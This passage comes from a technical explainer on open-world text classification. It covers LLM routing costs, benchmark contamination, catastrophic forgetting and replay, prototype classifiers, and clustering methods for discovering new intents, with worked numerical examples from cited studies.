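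DistilBERT can't reject queries, so the system can detect an out-of-scope query only if it passes the query to Llama. On the supplement shop's data, the strictest routing threshold passed 70% of the out-of-scope queries to Llama, so recall could not exceed 70%. The most generous threshold passed on 96%, and recall was 74.4%, so Llama rejected about 78% of the out-of-scope queries it received. At that threshold, most of the missed queries had reached Llama but were not rejected, so lowering the threshold further would add little recall.

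#### Cost per thousand queries

The cost depends on the share of queries sent on to the large language model. For the supplement shop, Zaera and colleagues report shares of 70% to 96% for out-of-scope queries and 40% to 88% for known queries that DistilBERT mislabels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 queries are novel and that DistilBERT mislabels 95 of the other 950, and assume that the system sends on 10% of the correctly labelled queries at the low setting and 30% at the high one. Rodrigues and Vas give a price of $0.25 per 1,000 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5.

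| Queries sent on | Low setting | High setting | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, out of 50 | 35 | 48 | 50 |
| Known but mislabelled, out of 95 | 38 | 84 | 95 |
| Known and correctly labelled, out of 855 | 86 | 257 | 855 |
| Total | 159 | 389 | 1,000 |
| Cost at $0.25 per 1,000 calls | $0.04 | $0.10 | $0.25 |

Correctly labelled queries make up most of the bill because there are so many of them, even though the system sends on only a minority. Real prices will differ, because a prompt with 150 labels costs more than one with three, and a team that runs Llama itself pays for hardware instead of calls.

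For a system with 50,000 queries a day, the high setting in the table would save less than $8 a day compared with sending every query to Haiku. Speed is usually a better reason for routing. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 981 milliseconds for a call to Haiku and 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa on their own machine. At the high setting, RoBERTa would answer 61% of queries.

The saving shrinks when novel queries are common. About 68% of the gaming site's test queries are out of scope, and the setting that forwards the most queries sends 98% of those to the language model. That would be two thirds of the traffic, before counting any in-scope queries.

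#### Queries that only one of the two models rejects

Routing also misses novel texts that the small classifier rates as familiar. Grote and colleagues compared the majority vote of their four language models with that of three small few-shot classifiers. The following results are for texts from unknown classes.

| | Language models reject | Language models accept |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers reject | 19.4% | 18.6% |
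| Small classifiers accept | 22.6% | 39.4% |

The language models caught 42% of the novel texts and the small classifiers caught 38%. Together they caught 60.6%. A router that relies on the small classifier's uncertainty would never send the language model some of the 22.6% that only the language models reject. The language model might also overrule the small classifier on the 18.6% that only the small classifiers reject.

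A team could instead report a text as novel if either model rejects it, but it would then get both models' false alarms. At least one of the two groups gave a wrong answer for 15.4% of the known texts, although some of these errors confused one known class with another rather than rejecting the text. Grote and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a person.

### What "unseen" means for a pre-trained model

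A class withheld from training is new to a classifier's output layer, but a language model has usually been pre-trained on text about it. The pre-training text may even include the benchmark itself, since CLINC150's queries and labels have been public since 2019.

Testing a language model on new classes that appeared in its pretraining data is often fair. A bank that adds a service will usually add one that other banks already offer, so pretraining will help in use as it did in the test. The test is misleading when the new classes that arise in use are absent from the pretraining data, as COVID-19 was from BERT's.

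Testing a language model on a benchmark it has trained on is never fair, because a model that has memorised which queries are out of scope won't have memorised the queries it receives later. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that their language models may have trained on the three public datasets in their test. Memorisation could also lower a score. A model that remembers the original label of a withheld query may answer with that label even though it isn't on the list, and a strict scoring program would count this as an error.

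One control is to test on private data. Sali and Toraman used three public datasets and three private ones they collected from real applications in banking, insurance and telecommunications. These are their average novel F1 scores with half of the intents known.

| Method | Public datasets | Private datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with a threshold | 71.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 82.2% | 81.1% |
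| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 84.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o, checking one proposed label | 89.1% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o scored only 1 to 3 points lower on the private datasets, which it can hardly have seen, so memorised benchmarks probably don't explain most of its performance. However, when the prompt contained only names, its lead over the small classifier shrank from 10 points to 2. Some of that change may come from the classifier's fixed threshold of 0.9. The private datasets have only 5 to 10 training queries per intent, which probably made the classifier less confident and therefore more likely to reject queries. The datasets also differ in difficulty, and three of each kind is a small sample.

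To test a model on classes it did not meet in training, a tester needs classes that arose after its training data end, such as news topics from later months. Private company data don't meet this need, because customers ask about familiar things. Comparing recall on the new topics with recall on older topics from the same news site, withheld in the same way, would show how much of any drop comes from the new subject matter rather than the site's style. A tester could also invent products with made-up names, but the odd names may make them too easy to reject.

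A tester who can only use a public benchmark can have people write new queries for it, following the original instructions, and compare the model's scores on the old and new queries. The number of new queries limits how small a difference this comparison can detect. If a model rejects about 80% of queries from unknown classes, and the test has 1,000 old queries and 200 new ones, the difference between the two rejection rates has a standard error of about 3 points. A gap of 5 points could easily be chance, but a gap of 15 points would be strong evidence that the model had seen the old queries or that the new ones are harder. Reading a sample of both sets would help to tell which.

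## Updating the classifier once new classes are labelled

Labelling the rejected COVID-19 articles doesn't by itself change the four-topic classifier, which still has four outputs and will reject or mislabel the next such article. The team has to update it to recognise the fifth topic without making it worse at the other four. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) describes this task for images as continuously detecting new classes and then updating the system to include them. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, presents a cycle in which a system rejects unknown inputs, discovers new classes among them and learns those classes without retraining from scratch.

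### The review-author task from detection to update

Few studies of text classifiers both detect new classes and learn them on the same data. NoveltyTask, by Varshney and colleagues, does so with the task of identifying who wrote a review. A BERT classifier first receives 100 reviews by each of 100 known and 100 novel authors, and has to detect the reviews by novel authors. It then receives author labels for those it detected, and has to classify another 100,000 reviews by author, 500 from each.

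Varshney and colleagues compared six ways of scoring the reviews at the detection stage:

- the maximum softmax probability
- the Euclidean distance of a review's 100 class probabilities from those of all the reviews
- the Mahalanobis distance of the same probabilities
- the mean of the probabilities left after removing the highest
- a classifier with placeholder outputs
- a few-shot method that compares each review with one prototype per class.

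With each method, they flagged the 1,000 least familiar reviews as novel, then the 2,000 least familiar, and so on up to 10,000. They ranked the methods by the area under the resulting F1 curve, and maximum softmax probability came first.

This supports the softmax baseline less than it seems to. Both distance scores use the classifier's output probabilities, not its embeddings, and the test includes neither energy nor kNN. The fourth score also can't be quite as described. The mean of the other 99 probabilities is (1 − top probability)/99, so this score should rank the reviews exactly as maximum softmax probability does, but with 2,000 reports and full retraining, the two led to overall F1 scores of 46% and 57%.

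### Three ways to use the feedback

The next step is to train on the feedback set. Varshney and colleagues tried three updates:

1. Train a new classifier on all 50,000 original reviews and the feedback set.
2. Give the original classifier spare outputs from the start, then train it further on the feedback set alone.
3. Do the same, but add a sample of the original reviews to the feedback set.

These are the results for maximum softmax probability with 10,000 reviews reported.

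| Update | Known recall | Novel recall | Known F1 | Novel F1 | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everything | 89.1% | 64.0% | 80.8% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Feedback set alone | 1.3% | 80.5% | 2.3% | 62.6% | 37.5% |
| Feedback set and old sample | 84.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 76.8% | 80.6% |

(The published tables print each method's name below its results. Anyone who takes the names as headings will get slightly different figures, with overall F1 scores of 78.4%, 38.1% and 80.7%.)

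The second row is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old classes when a model trains further on new ones only. Suppose a team adds a pandemic output to the news classifier and trains it on pandemic articles alone. For the first article, the classifier gives 60% to politics, 25% to economy, 8% to technology, 2% to sport and 5% to pandemic. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each logit is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The training step therefore lowers the politics logit in proportion to 0.60 and raises the pandemic logit in proportion to 0.95. Politics articles share many words with pandemic articles, so their politics logits fall too, and the training data contain no politics articles to raise them again.

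More feedback lowers known recall further because it means more such steps. Known recall was 31.7% after training on the feedback from 1,000 reports, 7.9% after 5,000 and 1.3% after 10,000. Novel recall is highest with this update, but only because the classifier has largely stopped assigning reviews to the known authors. A team that tested the updated classifier only on the new classes would think the update had worked very well.

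Adding old reviews prevents most of the loss. For each known author, Varshney and colleagues sampled as many old reviews as the feedback set contained for the novel author with the most reviews. With 10,000 reports, the classifier had correctly detected 55 to 95 reviews by each novel author, mostly 76 to 85. The update therefore used roughly 9,500 old reviews and 8,000 new ones, less than a third of the 58,000 needed for full retraining.

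The smaller set also gave a slightly better overall F1, probably because it is balanced. Suppose a review fits a known and a novel author equally well. A classifier trained on 500 reviews by the known author and 80 by the novel one should give the known author a probability of 500/580, or 86%. With 95 and 80 reviews, that probability should fall to 54%. The results fit this explanation, since the balanced sample raised novel recall by 11 points and lowered known recall by 5. Retraining on all the data with a higher weight for each new text could achieve a similar balance, but Varshney and colleagues did not try this.

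The classifier trained on the balanced sample gives more correct answers than the retrained one only when novel authors write more than about 31% of the later reviews. If they write only 5%, the retrained classifier will name the author correctly for 87.9% of reviews, and the one trained on the balanced sample for 83.7%. The overall F1 doesn't show this because half of the test reviews are by novel authors.

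### How much depends on the number of reports

Varshney and colleagues conclude that the methods achieve "considerably low performance". Whether this is fair depends largely on how many reviews the system reports. The researchers also repeated the test with 200 and 500 detection reviews per author instead of 100. All results below are for maximum softmax probability.

| Detection reviews per author | Reviews reported | Novel recall, retrained | Overall F1, retrained | Overall F1, with old sample |
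|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.7% | 45.6% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 22.5% | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 46.5% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 64.0% | 78.2% | 80.6% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 78.6% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92.2% | 90.7% | 91.6% |

The phrase fits the first row, where 1,000 reports provide at most ten examples per novel author on average and the retrained classifier recognises hardly any of these authors. It doesn't fit the fourth row, where an F1 of about 80% from fewer than 100 reviews per new author is respectable, given that guessing among 200 authors would be right 0.5% of the time.

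Varshney and colleagues also write that the system has difficulty adapting to novel authors, partly because there are few examples. The last row suggests that the number of examples explains most of the difficulty. With up to 500 reviews per novel author, the retrained classifier recognised the novel authors slightly more often than the known ones (92.2% against 88.5%). The gap between it and the version trained with an old sample also shrank from 2.4 points to 0.9, as expected if unequal class sizes caused the gap.

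The choice of detector mattered little by comparison. With 10,000 reports and full retraining, four of the six detectors led to overall F1 scores between 77.3% and 78.4%, and only one led to a score below 74%.

NoveltyTask doesn't account for the time someone must spend reading the reports. If about 8,000 of the 10,000 reports are correct, the other 2,000 are false alarms. At 30 seconds each, reading all the reports takes 83 hours, including 17 spent on false alarms. This assumes half of the reviews are novel, and the share of false alarms would be far higher if novel reviews were rare. The feedback set also leaves out the labels of the false alarms, which a real team would already have from reading the reports and should use. False alarms make good training examples because they are texts from known classes that the classifier was unsure about.

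The feedback set is also biased towards the novel reviews that looked least like the work of known authors. A review by a novel author who writes much like a known one gets a confident wrong label and never reaches the reviewers or the training set, so the updated classifier may keep making the same mistake. A team can check for such errors by hand-labelling a few hundred accepted texts chosen at random. Any that belong to new classes are especially valuable for the update.

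All classes in NoveltyTask are the same size, a limitation Varshney and colleagues acknowledge. News topics vary in size. A pandemic might produce thousands of articles in a month while another new topic produces six, and an update that works well for the first may help little with the second.

### Replay and its substitutes

Training on old texts alongside new ones is called replay or rehearsal. *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension* (2025), which studies models that tag names in text, describes it as one of the most effective ways to reduce forgetting. *SuRe* (2025) supports this for language models, arguing that earlier studies often underestimated replay in class-incremental learning, where new classes join the old ones and the model must choose among all of them.

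*SuRe* distinguishes class-incremental learning from two other settings. In domain-incremental learning, the data come from a new domain, as when a film-review classifier starts to receive book reviews. In task-incremental learning, the model learns one task after another and receives each text's task label at test time. Researchers often consider class-incremental learning the hardest of the three, because the model has to separate old classes from new ones without having seen them together. Replay removes this difficulty by putting examples of both in the same training batches.

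Replay requires the old texts, and a bank may have had to delete its customers' messages. One substitute is to generate texts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a language model of 2 million parameters on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1000. The model generated its own replay data instead of storing examples, and this eliminated the forgetting.

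The paper explains why this works. Let p_old be the model before the update and p_new the model during it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one, is

D(p_old ‖ p_new) = average of [log p_old(x) − log p_new(x)] over texts x generated by the old model

The first term doesn't change during training, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the average of −log p_new(x), the ordinary language-modelling loss on the generated texts. Training on the old model's output therefore pulls the new model towards the old one on the kinds of text the old one produces.

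A BERT classifier only outputs labels, so a team would need a separate model to generate texts. Generated customer messages may also be less varied than real ones, a problem that hardly arises with three-digit sums.

Another substitute is distillation, which uses the old classifier's outputs as targets. The team runs each new text through the old classifier and trains the new one with a penalty for changing the old classes' logits. This limits how much those logits move, but it doesn't limit the new class's logit. Suppose a politics article has logits of 4 for politics and 1 for economy. If training raises its pandemic logit to 5, the article is mislabelled as pandemic even though neither old logit has changed.

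Regularisation penalises changes to the weights themselves. In elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, the loss is

loss on new texts + (λ/2) × sum of F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

where θ_i is a weight in the network, F_i estimates how much the old classes depend on it and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2λ to the loss if F_i is 10, but only 0.002λ if F_i is 0.1. The classifier therefore learns the new classes mainly through weights that the old ones hardly use. Like distillation, this does not show the model any old and new texts side by side.

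A low learning rate also limits forgetting, and *Forgetting in Language Models* uses 0.00001 for this reason. It isn't enough by itself, since Varshney and colleagues used rates of 0.00001 to 0.00005 and the classifier still forgot the authors it already knew. If the old texts are available, including a balanced sample of them in training is the simplest remedy and the one with the most direct evidence for text classification.

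Much research on forgetting trains models on a series of separate tasks, which is further from ordinary use than adding classes to an existing classifier. *Forget About It* (2025), for instance, trains models in turn on entity types in DBpedia, sentiment in Amazon reviews, question topics in Yahoo Answers and news topics in AG News. *Update Frequently, Update Fast* (2020) had earlier criticised the usual task-incremental set-up as far from real applications. A method that preserves accuracy on four separate tasks may still leave a classifier confusing a new banking intent with the most similar old one.

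### What the encoder keeps

A classifier that no longer recognises its old classes may still encode the information needed to do so. *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* (2023) trained BERT on several text classification tasks in turn. At each stage, it trained a fresh output layer for the earlier tasks on top of the current encoder and compared it with the original one. With fresh output layers, BERT kept most of its ability to classify texts from earlier tasks, as did other pre-trained language models.

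Much of the apparent forgetting therefore seems to happen in the output layer. *Learn or Recall?* (2023) examines one possible reason, a bias in the length of the classes' weight vectors. The logit of a class is the length of its weight vector times the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between the two. If a new class's weight vector is twice as long as an old class's, the new class gets twice the logit at the same angle.

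These experiments kept the tasks separate, so they don't show that a new output layer could distinguish old classes from new ones. A team can test this by freezing the updated encoder and training a new output layer on a few labelled texts from each class, old and new. If accuracy on the old classes recovers, the loss came only from the old output layer, and the new one fixes it. If it doesn't, the encoder has changed too much, and the team should go back to the version from before the update.

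### Prototypes on a frozen encoder

If the encoder keeps most of what the classifier needs, a team can leave it alone and represent each class by a prototype, the average embedding of its texts. Adding a class then takes one average and no training. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (2026) does this for network traffic, with steps that would be the same for text:

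1. Compute the embedding of each labelled example of the new class and scale it to length 1.
2. Average these embeddings and scale the average to length 1. This is the prototype.
3. For a new input, compute the cosine similarity to every prototype and multiply it by a constant γ to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax to the logits.

Suppose a new class has three examples with embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Their average is (0.80, 0.47), and scaling it to length 1 gives the class prototype, (0.86, 0.50). A query at (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of 0.97 to this prototype and 0.71 to an old prototype at (0, 1). If the similarities are multiplied by γ = 10 before the softmax, the new class gets a probability of 93%. With γ = 1 it gets 56%, so the right threshold on this probability depends heavily on γ. All prototypes have the same length, so no class gains an advantage from a longer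 vector.

Adding a prototype leaves the others unchanged, but it can still change which class a text is assigned to. If the new class is "frozen card" and its prototype lies close to the one for "lost card", some messages about lost cards will now be nearer to the new prototype and be misclassified. A frozen encoder also can't learn new distinctions. If it represents two authors' styles in the same way, adding more labelled reviews won't separate their prototypes.

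Retraining the encoder would allow new distinctions but make the stored prototypes out of date. As the encoder adjusts to new classes, the embeddings of old texts move, so prototypes computed earlier no longer match their classes. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) and *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) address this problem, called prototype drift. A team can recompute the prototypes by averaging the new embeddings if it still has the old texts. Otherwise, it has to estimate how far each class has moved.

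A single average also represents a class poorly if its texts form separate groups, which is also a problem when drawing boundaries around known classes. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) splits each image class into clusters and stores a mean and a variance for each cluster. *EFC++* (2025) stores one mean and a covariance matrix per class. To replay old classes without storing their images, it draws artificial embeddings from the distribution these define and trains the output layer on them together with the new classes.

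For text, the saving in memory may not be worthwhile. The covariance matrix of BERT's embeddings takes about as much memory as 384 stored embeddings, so a class with 100 texts takes less if the team keeps all its embeddings. Those are also real examples, not draws from an assumed bell curve. Most of this recent work concerns images and other data, so its procedures carry over to text but its scores don't. One reason for caution with language is that *Update Frequently, Update Fast* lists freezing layers during fine-tuning among its negative results for a system that turns requests into structured commands.

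### Learning to accept classes

Prototypes use a fixed rule, the cosine, to compare a text with a class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification*, trained a network to make this comparison for any class, including classes that did not exist when they trained it. (They are a different group from Xu, Kang and Lü.) Their method, L2AC, stands for "learning to accept classes" and stores labelled examples of each known class. It handles a new text as follows:

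1. An encoder turns the text into an embedding.
2. For each class, the system finds the five stored examples with the highest cosine similarity to the text.
3. A matching network compares the text with each of the five and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.
4. A second network combines the five scores into the probability that the text belongs to the class.
5. If no class gets more than 50%, the system rejects the text. Otherwise it chooses the class with the highest probability.

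The team adds a class by storing its examples and removes a class by deleting them. The 50% threshold stays the same because the network learned to decide whether a text belongs to a class, whichever class it is given.

The network is trained on product descriptions from 900 Amazon categories and validated on another 100. Training pairs each product with its five nearest neighbours from its own category, as matches, and with neighbours from each of the nine most similar other categories, as non-matches. Similar categories make the task hard enough to be useful, since learning to tell kettles from novels would do little to help the network tell kettles from coffee makers.

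Xu and colleagues tested L2AC on 100 further categories, with 25, 50 or 75 of them known and 100 stored products in each. They compared it with DOC, which has one yes-or-no output per class and which they retrained from scratch for each set of known classes. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the known classes and the novel one.

| Known classes | DOC | DOC with L2AC's encoder | L2AC, one neighbour | L2AC, five neighbours |
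|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.8% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 50 | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| 75 | 87.9% | 87.9% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

L2AC matched or beat a retrained classifier without any training on the classes in the test. It leads DOC with the same encoder by almost 6 points with 25 known classes, but by almost zero with 75, when fewer test products come from unknown classes. With 75 known classes, DOC with this encoder and a plain threshold of 50% reached 88.3%, slightly above L2AC. L2AC is therefore mainly better at rejecting products from unknown classes, and it can add a class in seconds.

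That convenience requires a lot of data beforehand. The encoder was trained on 400,000 products from 1,000 categories, and the matching network on 90,000 more. Amazon has that many categories to train on, far more than a bank with 77 intents. Today a pre-trained sentence encoder could remove the need for the first set, but the matching network would still need many related classes to learn from. The test also used 100 correctly labelled stored examples per class, more than NoveltyTask's feedback set contains for any author.

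Prompted language models offer a similar convenience without this training, because a team can add a class by adding its name to the prompt. However, in Sali and Toraman's tests, GPT-4o rejected fewer novel queries as the list of known labels grew, so each added class makes the next new one slightly harder to detect.

### One mechanism for both steps

NoveltyTask allows any of its detectors to be followed by any of its update methods. *BOWL* (Kamath, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) instead bases both detection and updating on the batch normalisation layers found in many image networks. These layers rescale the network's internal values and keep a running record of their mean and variance over the training data. If a new input produces values far from this record, it is probably unfamiliar. *BOWL* also uses the record to choose which examples are worth learning from and to update the model.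 Kamath and colleagues report less forgetting and efficient training with less data.

The idea does not transfer directly to most text classifiers. BERT and similar models use layer normalisation, which rescales each text by its own mean and variance and stores no statistics from earlier texts. A team could compute means and variances of the embeddings separately, but that would mean returning to the Mahalanobis distance for detection and to stored class statistics for the update.

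The choice of which examples to learn from could matter a lot in practice. In NoveltyTask, the system learns from every novel review it detects, although the eightieth review by an author probably adds less than the eighth. If reviewers can label only 2,000 texts, spreading them over all the apparent new classes is likely to help more than labelling the 2,000 least familiar texts, many of which may belong to the same few authors.

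### Testing the updated classifier

A single accuracy figure for the updated classifier can hide a drop in accuracy on the old classes. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026), which compares class-incremental methods on frozen protein encoders, uses three standard measures that apply equally well to text. All three measures are calculated from a table of accuracies on each group of classes after each update. Here is an invented example for a news classifier with two updates.

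| | Original topics | First new topics | Second new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| After original training | 94% | | |
| After first update | 88% | 80% | |
| After second update | 83% | 76% | 82% |

- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 80.3%.
- Forgetting is the average drop from a group's best accuracy to its last one, leaving out the newest group. The drops are 11 and 4 points, so forgetting is 7.5 points.
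- Plasticity is the average accuracy on each group just after the classifier learned it, here the mean of 94%, 80% and 82%, or 85.3%.

Some of the 11 points lost on the original topics come from having more topics to choose from, rather than from forgetting. Even a classifier trained from scratch on all the topics would make more mistakes. If such a classifier reached 86% on the original topics, 8 of the 11 points would come from the harder task and only 3 from the way the team updated the model. Full retraining is therefore useful as an occasional control, even for a team that normally uses a method requiring less computation.

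The team should also check that the updated classifier can still reject texts from unknown classes, because more new classes will come. The old threshold may no longer be right, since adding outputs to a softmax layer without changing the old logits lowers the probabilities of the old classes. For example, suppose the threshold is 50% and a text from a known class has a top probability of 70%. If the new outputs increase the softmax denominator by half, that probability falls to 47%, and the system rejects a text it used to accept. The team should therefore set the threshold again on held-out texts from all K+N classes. It should also leave at least one labelled class out of the update and measure how well the updated classifier detects it as new.

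## Learning new classes without labels

In NoveltyTask, someone supplied the author of every review the system detected as novel. If nobody labels the rejected texts, the system has to find the new classes itself. It usually turns the texts into embeddings, clusters them, estimates the number of classes, names each cluster and retrains the classifier on the most typical texts of each.

*NILC* (Wang, Yang and Lin, 2025) defines new intent discovery as sorting unlabelled user requests into both known and new intents. In the unsupervised version, no requests are labelled. In the semi-supervised version, typically at most 10% of the training requests are labelled, and these cover at most 75% of the intents. Generalised category discovery, a term from image recognition, is the same task for classes of any kind. Novel category discovery is an older task that assumes the unlabelled data contain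 only new classes, an assumption that *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) considers potentially unrealistic.

A collection of rejected texts doesn't fully meet that assumption, because it includes false alarms. When 5% of the texts were novel, the detector in the base-rate example rejected 775 texts, and 475 of them belonged to known classes. Clustering those 775 texts would mostly produce clusters about politics and sport, which are already known. A team can identify such clusters by adding some labelled texts from known classes before clustering. If a cluster contains many labelled politics articles, it probably isn't a new topic.

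### Clustering the embeddings

The simplest source of embeddings is the classifier already in use. But it was trained to separate the known classes, so it may give two new classes similar embeddings. To check, a team can withhold two labelled classes from training and see whether clustering separates them. If it doesn't, a general sentence encoder may do better.

The usual clustering algorithm is k-means. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its texts. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A common variant, k-means++, starts with centres that are far apart.

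K-means minimises the total squared distance between texts and the centres of their clusters, so it tends to split large, varied classes and merge small ones. With 3,000 articles about a pandemic and 60 about a new tax, placing a second centre among the pandemic articles may reduce the total more than placing one among the tax articles. K-means also puts every text in a cluster, including one-off questions that belong to no class.

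The silhouette coefficient can reveal such problems without labels. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its cluster and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A text with a = 0.4 and b = 0.8 scores 0.5, and a text equally far from both clusters scores 0. If a cluster's average is near zero, someone should read a sample of its texts.

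### Matching clusters to true classes

To score a clustering, testers use a labelled dataset and hide the labels from the system. The system's cluster numbers are arbitrary, so testers must decide which class each cluster stands for. The Hungarian algorithm matches clusters to classes one-to-one so that as many texts as possible are correct. Here is an invented result for 300 articles.

| True class | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
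|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (known) | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Climate (new) | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Pandemic (new) | 0 | 55 | 45 |

The best assignment matches cluster 1 to politics, cluster 2 to the pandemic and cluster 3 to climate. This makes 90 + 55 + 10 = 155 articles correct, an accuracy of 52%.

One-to-one matching lowers the score of a system that divides classes more finely than the dataset does. Clusters 2 and 3 might separate articles about infections from articles about school closures, which an editor could find useful. But only one cluster can be matched to the pandemic class, so the 45 pandemic articles in cluster 3 count as errors.

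The matching also overstates a system's performance, because the tester uses the true labels to find the most favourable assignment. A team with unlabelled texts has to work out what each cluster means without those labels.

Scores rise further if the tester matches clusters to known and new classes separately. Cluster 1 can then count as politics in the score for known classes and as climate in the score for new ones. In the example, this would raise accuracy on new classes from 32.5% to (80 + 55)/200, or 67.5%. *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) found this practice in public code for novel category discovery and instead computes one assignment over all the unlabelled data.

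### DeepAligned clustering

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering New Intents with Deep Aligned Clustering*, use the clusters themselves as training labels. Their method, DeepAligned, works like this:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the labelled texts from known classes, then discard the output layer.
2. Compute embeddings of all the training texts, labelled and unlabelled, and group them with k-means.
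3. Match the new cluster centres to those from the previous round with the Hungarian algorithm, and renumber the clusters accordingly.
4. Train the network for one pass to predict each text's cluster number.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, using the silhouette coefficient to judge the clusters.
6. Run k-means on the final embeddings to group the test texts.

The third step is necessary because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Cluster 7 might contain questions about lost cards in one round and about exchange rates in the next. Without renumbering, the output layer would have to start again from random weights each round. This use of the Hungarian algorithm compares only cluster centres, so it needs no true labels.

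Zhang and colleagues tested DeepAligned with 75% of the intents known, 10% of the training data labelled and the true number of intents given. NMI (normalised mutual information) measures how much information a text's cluster gives about its class. ARI (the adjusted Rand index) measures how often the clustering correctly groups or separates pairs of texts, corrected for chance.

| Method | CLINC150 accuracy | CLINC150 NMI | CLINC150 ARI | BANKING77 accuracy |
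|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on averaged word vectors | 45.1% | 70.9% | 26.9% | 29.6% |
| DeepAligned without step 1 | 28.6% | 62.5% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| DeepAligned with a new output layer each round | 55.8% | 82.9% | 45.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepAligned | 86.5% | 93.9% | 79.8% | 64.9% |

Without labelled texts to start from, DeepAligned did worse than k-means on simple word vectors. The first clusters were probably poor, and the network then learned to reproduce them.

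The NMI figures overstate how good the clusters are. Randomly dividing CLINC150's 2,250 test queries into 150 groups of 15 would give an NMI of about 47%, because a group of 15 can contain at most 15 of the 150 intents. The ARI of this grouping would be close to zero.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the method finds new intents, since 113 of the 150 intents were known. If accuracy on the known intents was 95%, accuracy on the new ones would be only about 60%.

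### Estimating the number of classes

K-means requires the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance. A common way to choose k is to try several values and keep the one with the highest average silhouette coefficient. This method can never return one cluster, because the coefficient compares how close a text is to its own cluster with how close it is to another. If COVID-19 were the only new topic, the method would split its texts into two or more clusters.

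DeepAligned instead starts with too many clusters and counts only those of at least average size. In this set-up, CLINC150 has 18,000 training queries, or 120 per intent. With 300 initial clusters, the average size is 60 queries.

| How k-means splits an intent's 120 queries | Clusters counted |
|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | 1 |
| 60 and 60 | 2 |
| 40, 40 and 40 | 0 |

With 75% of intents known, this method estimated 129 intents for CLINC150, which has 150, and 67 for BANKING77, which has 77. With only 25% known, it estimated 122 and 66. But Zhang and colleagues started with exactly twice the true number of clusters, and a team with real data wouldn't know the true number.

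Underestimating the number of intents limits accuracy. Every intent in the CLINC150 test set has the same number of queries, so 129 clusters can be right for at most 129 of the 150 intents, or 86% of the queries. *Discovering New Intents Using Latent Variables* (2022) lists DeepAligned's accuracy with estimated numbers of intents as 77.2% on CLINC150 and 62.5% on BANKING77. These are 9.3 and 2.4 points lower than with the true numbers.

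The true number of new classes depends on their purpose. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* points out that both discovery tasks leave "category" undefined, which matters when the new classes are broader or narrower than the known ones. For example, "card problem" could be one banking intent or six. An estimate that is too low for a team's purpose will group requests that need different answers, while one that is too high will split requests that need the same answer across several clusters.

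### Asking a language model to compare and name clusters

A cluster needs a name before anyone can use it as a class. Traditionally, this is a list of words that are frequent in that cluster and rare in the others. Language models can instead write a name and description, and their judgements can also improve the clusters.

Zou, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *GLEAN*, combine these uses. (They are a different group from the one behind EliDecide.) Their method begins with a BERT model trained on the dataset, whose embeddings k-means divides into clusters. It then consults GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

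1. Find the 500 texts whose cluster is most uncertain.
2. For each of these texts, show the language model one text from each of the five nearest clusters and ask which is most similar.
3. Show the language model the ten texts nearest each cluster's centre and ask for a name and a short description.
4. For each uncertain text, ask which of these descriptions fits best.
5. Train BERT to move the embedding of each uncertain text towards the chosen text and the chosen description.

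GLEAN makes 25 passes through the data and repeats the questions every five passes. A final run of k-means then groups the texts, so the language model isn't needed to classify later ones. The table gives accuracy with 25% of classes known. CsePL and ALUP are earlier methods. CsePL doesn't use a language model, and ALUP uses one only to compare texts.

| Method | CLINC150 | BANKING77 | StackOverflow |
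|---|---|---|---|
| CsePL | 86.2% | 71.1% | 79.5% |
| ALUP | 88.4% | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| GLEAN without text comparisons | 88.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% |
| GLEAN without cluster descriptions | 88.2% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| GLEAN | 91.5% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

On BANKING77, accuracy on new classes rose from 47.5% before the first questions to 74.6% at the end, and accuracy on known classes rose from 67.5% to 80.9%. A full run cost less than a dollar.

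The language model's answers were often wrong, but they still added information. On the 300 most uncertain BANKING77 texts, the model picked a text from the right class 34% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the text with the closest embedding. Adding examples to the prompt and discarding low-confidence answers raised the model's accuracy to 47%.

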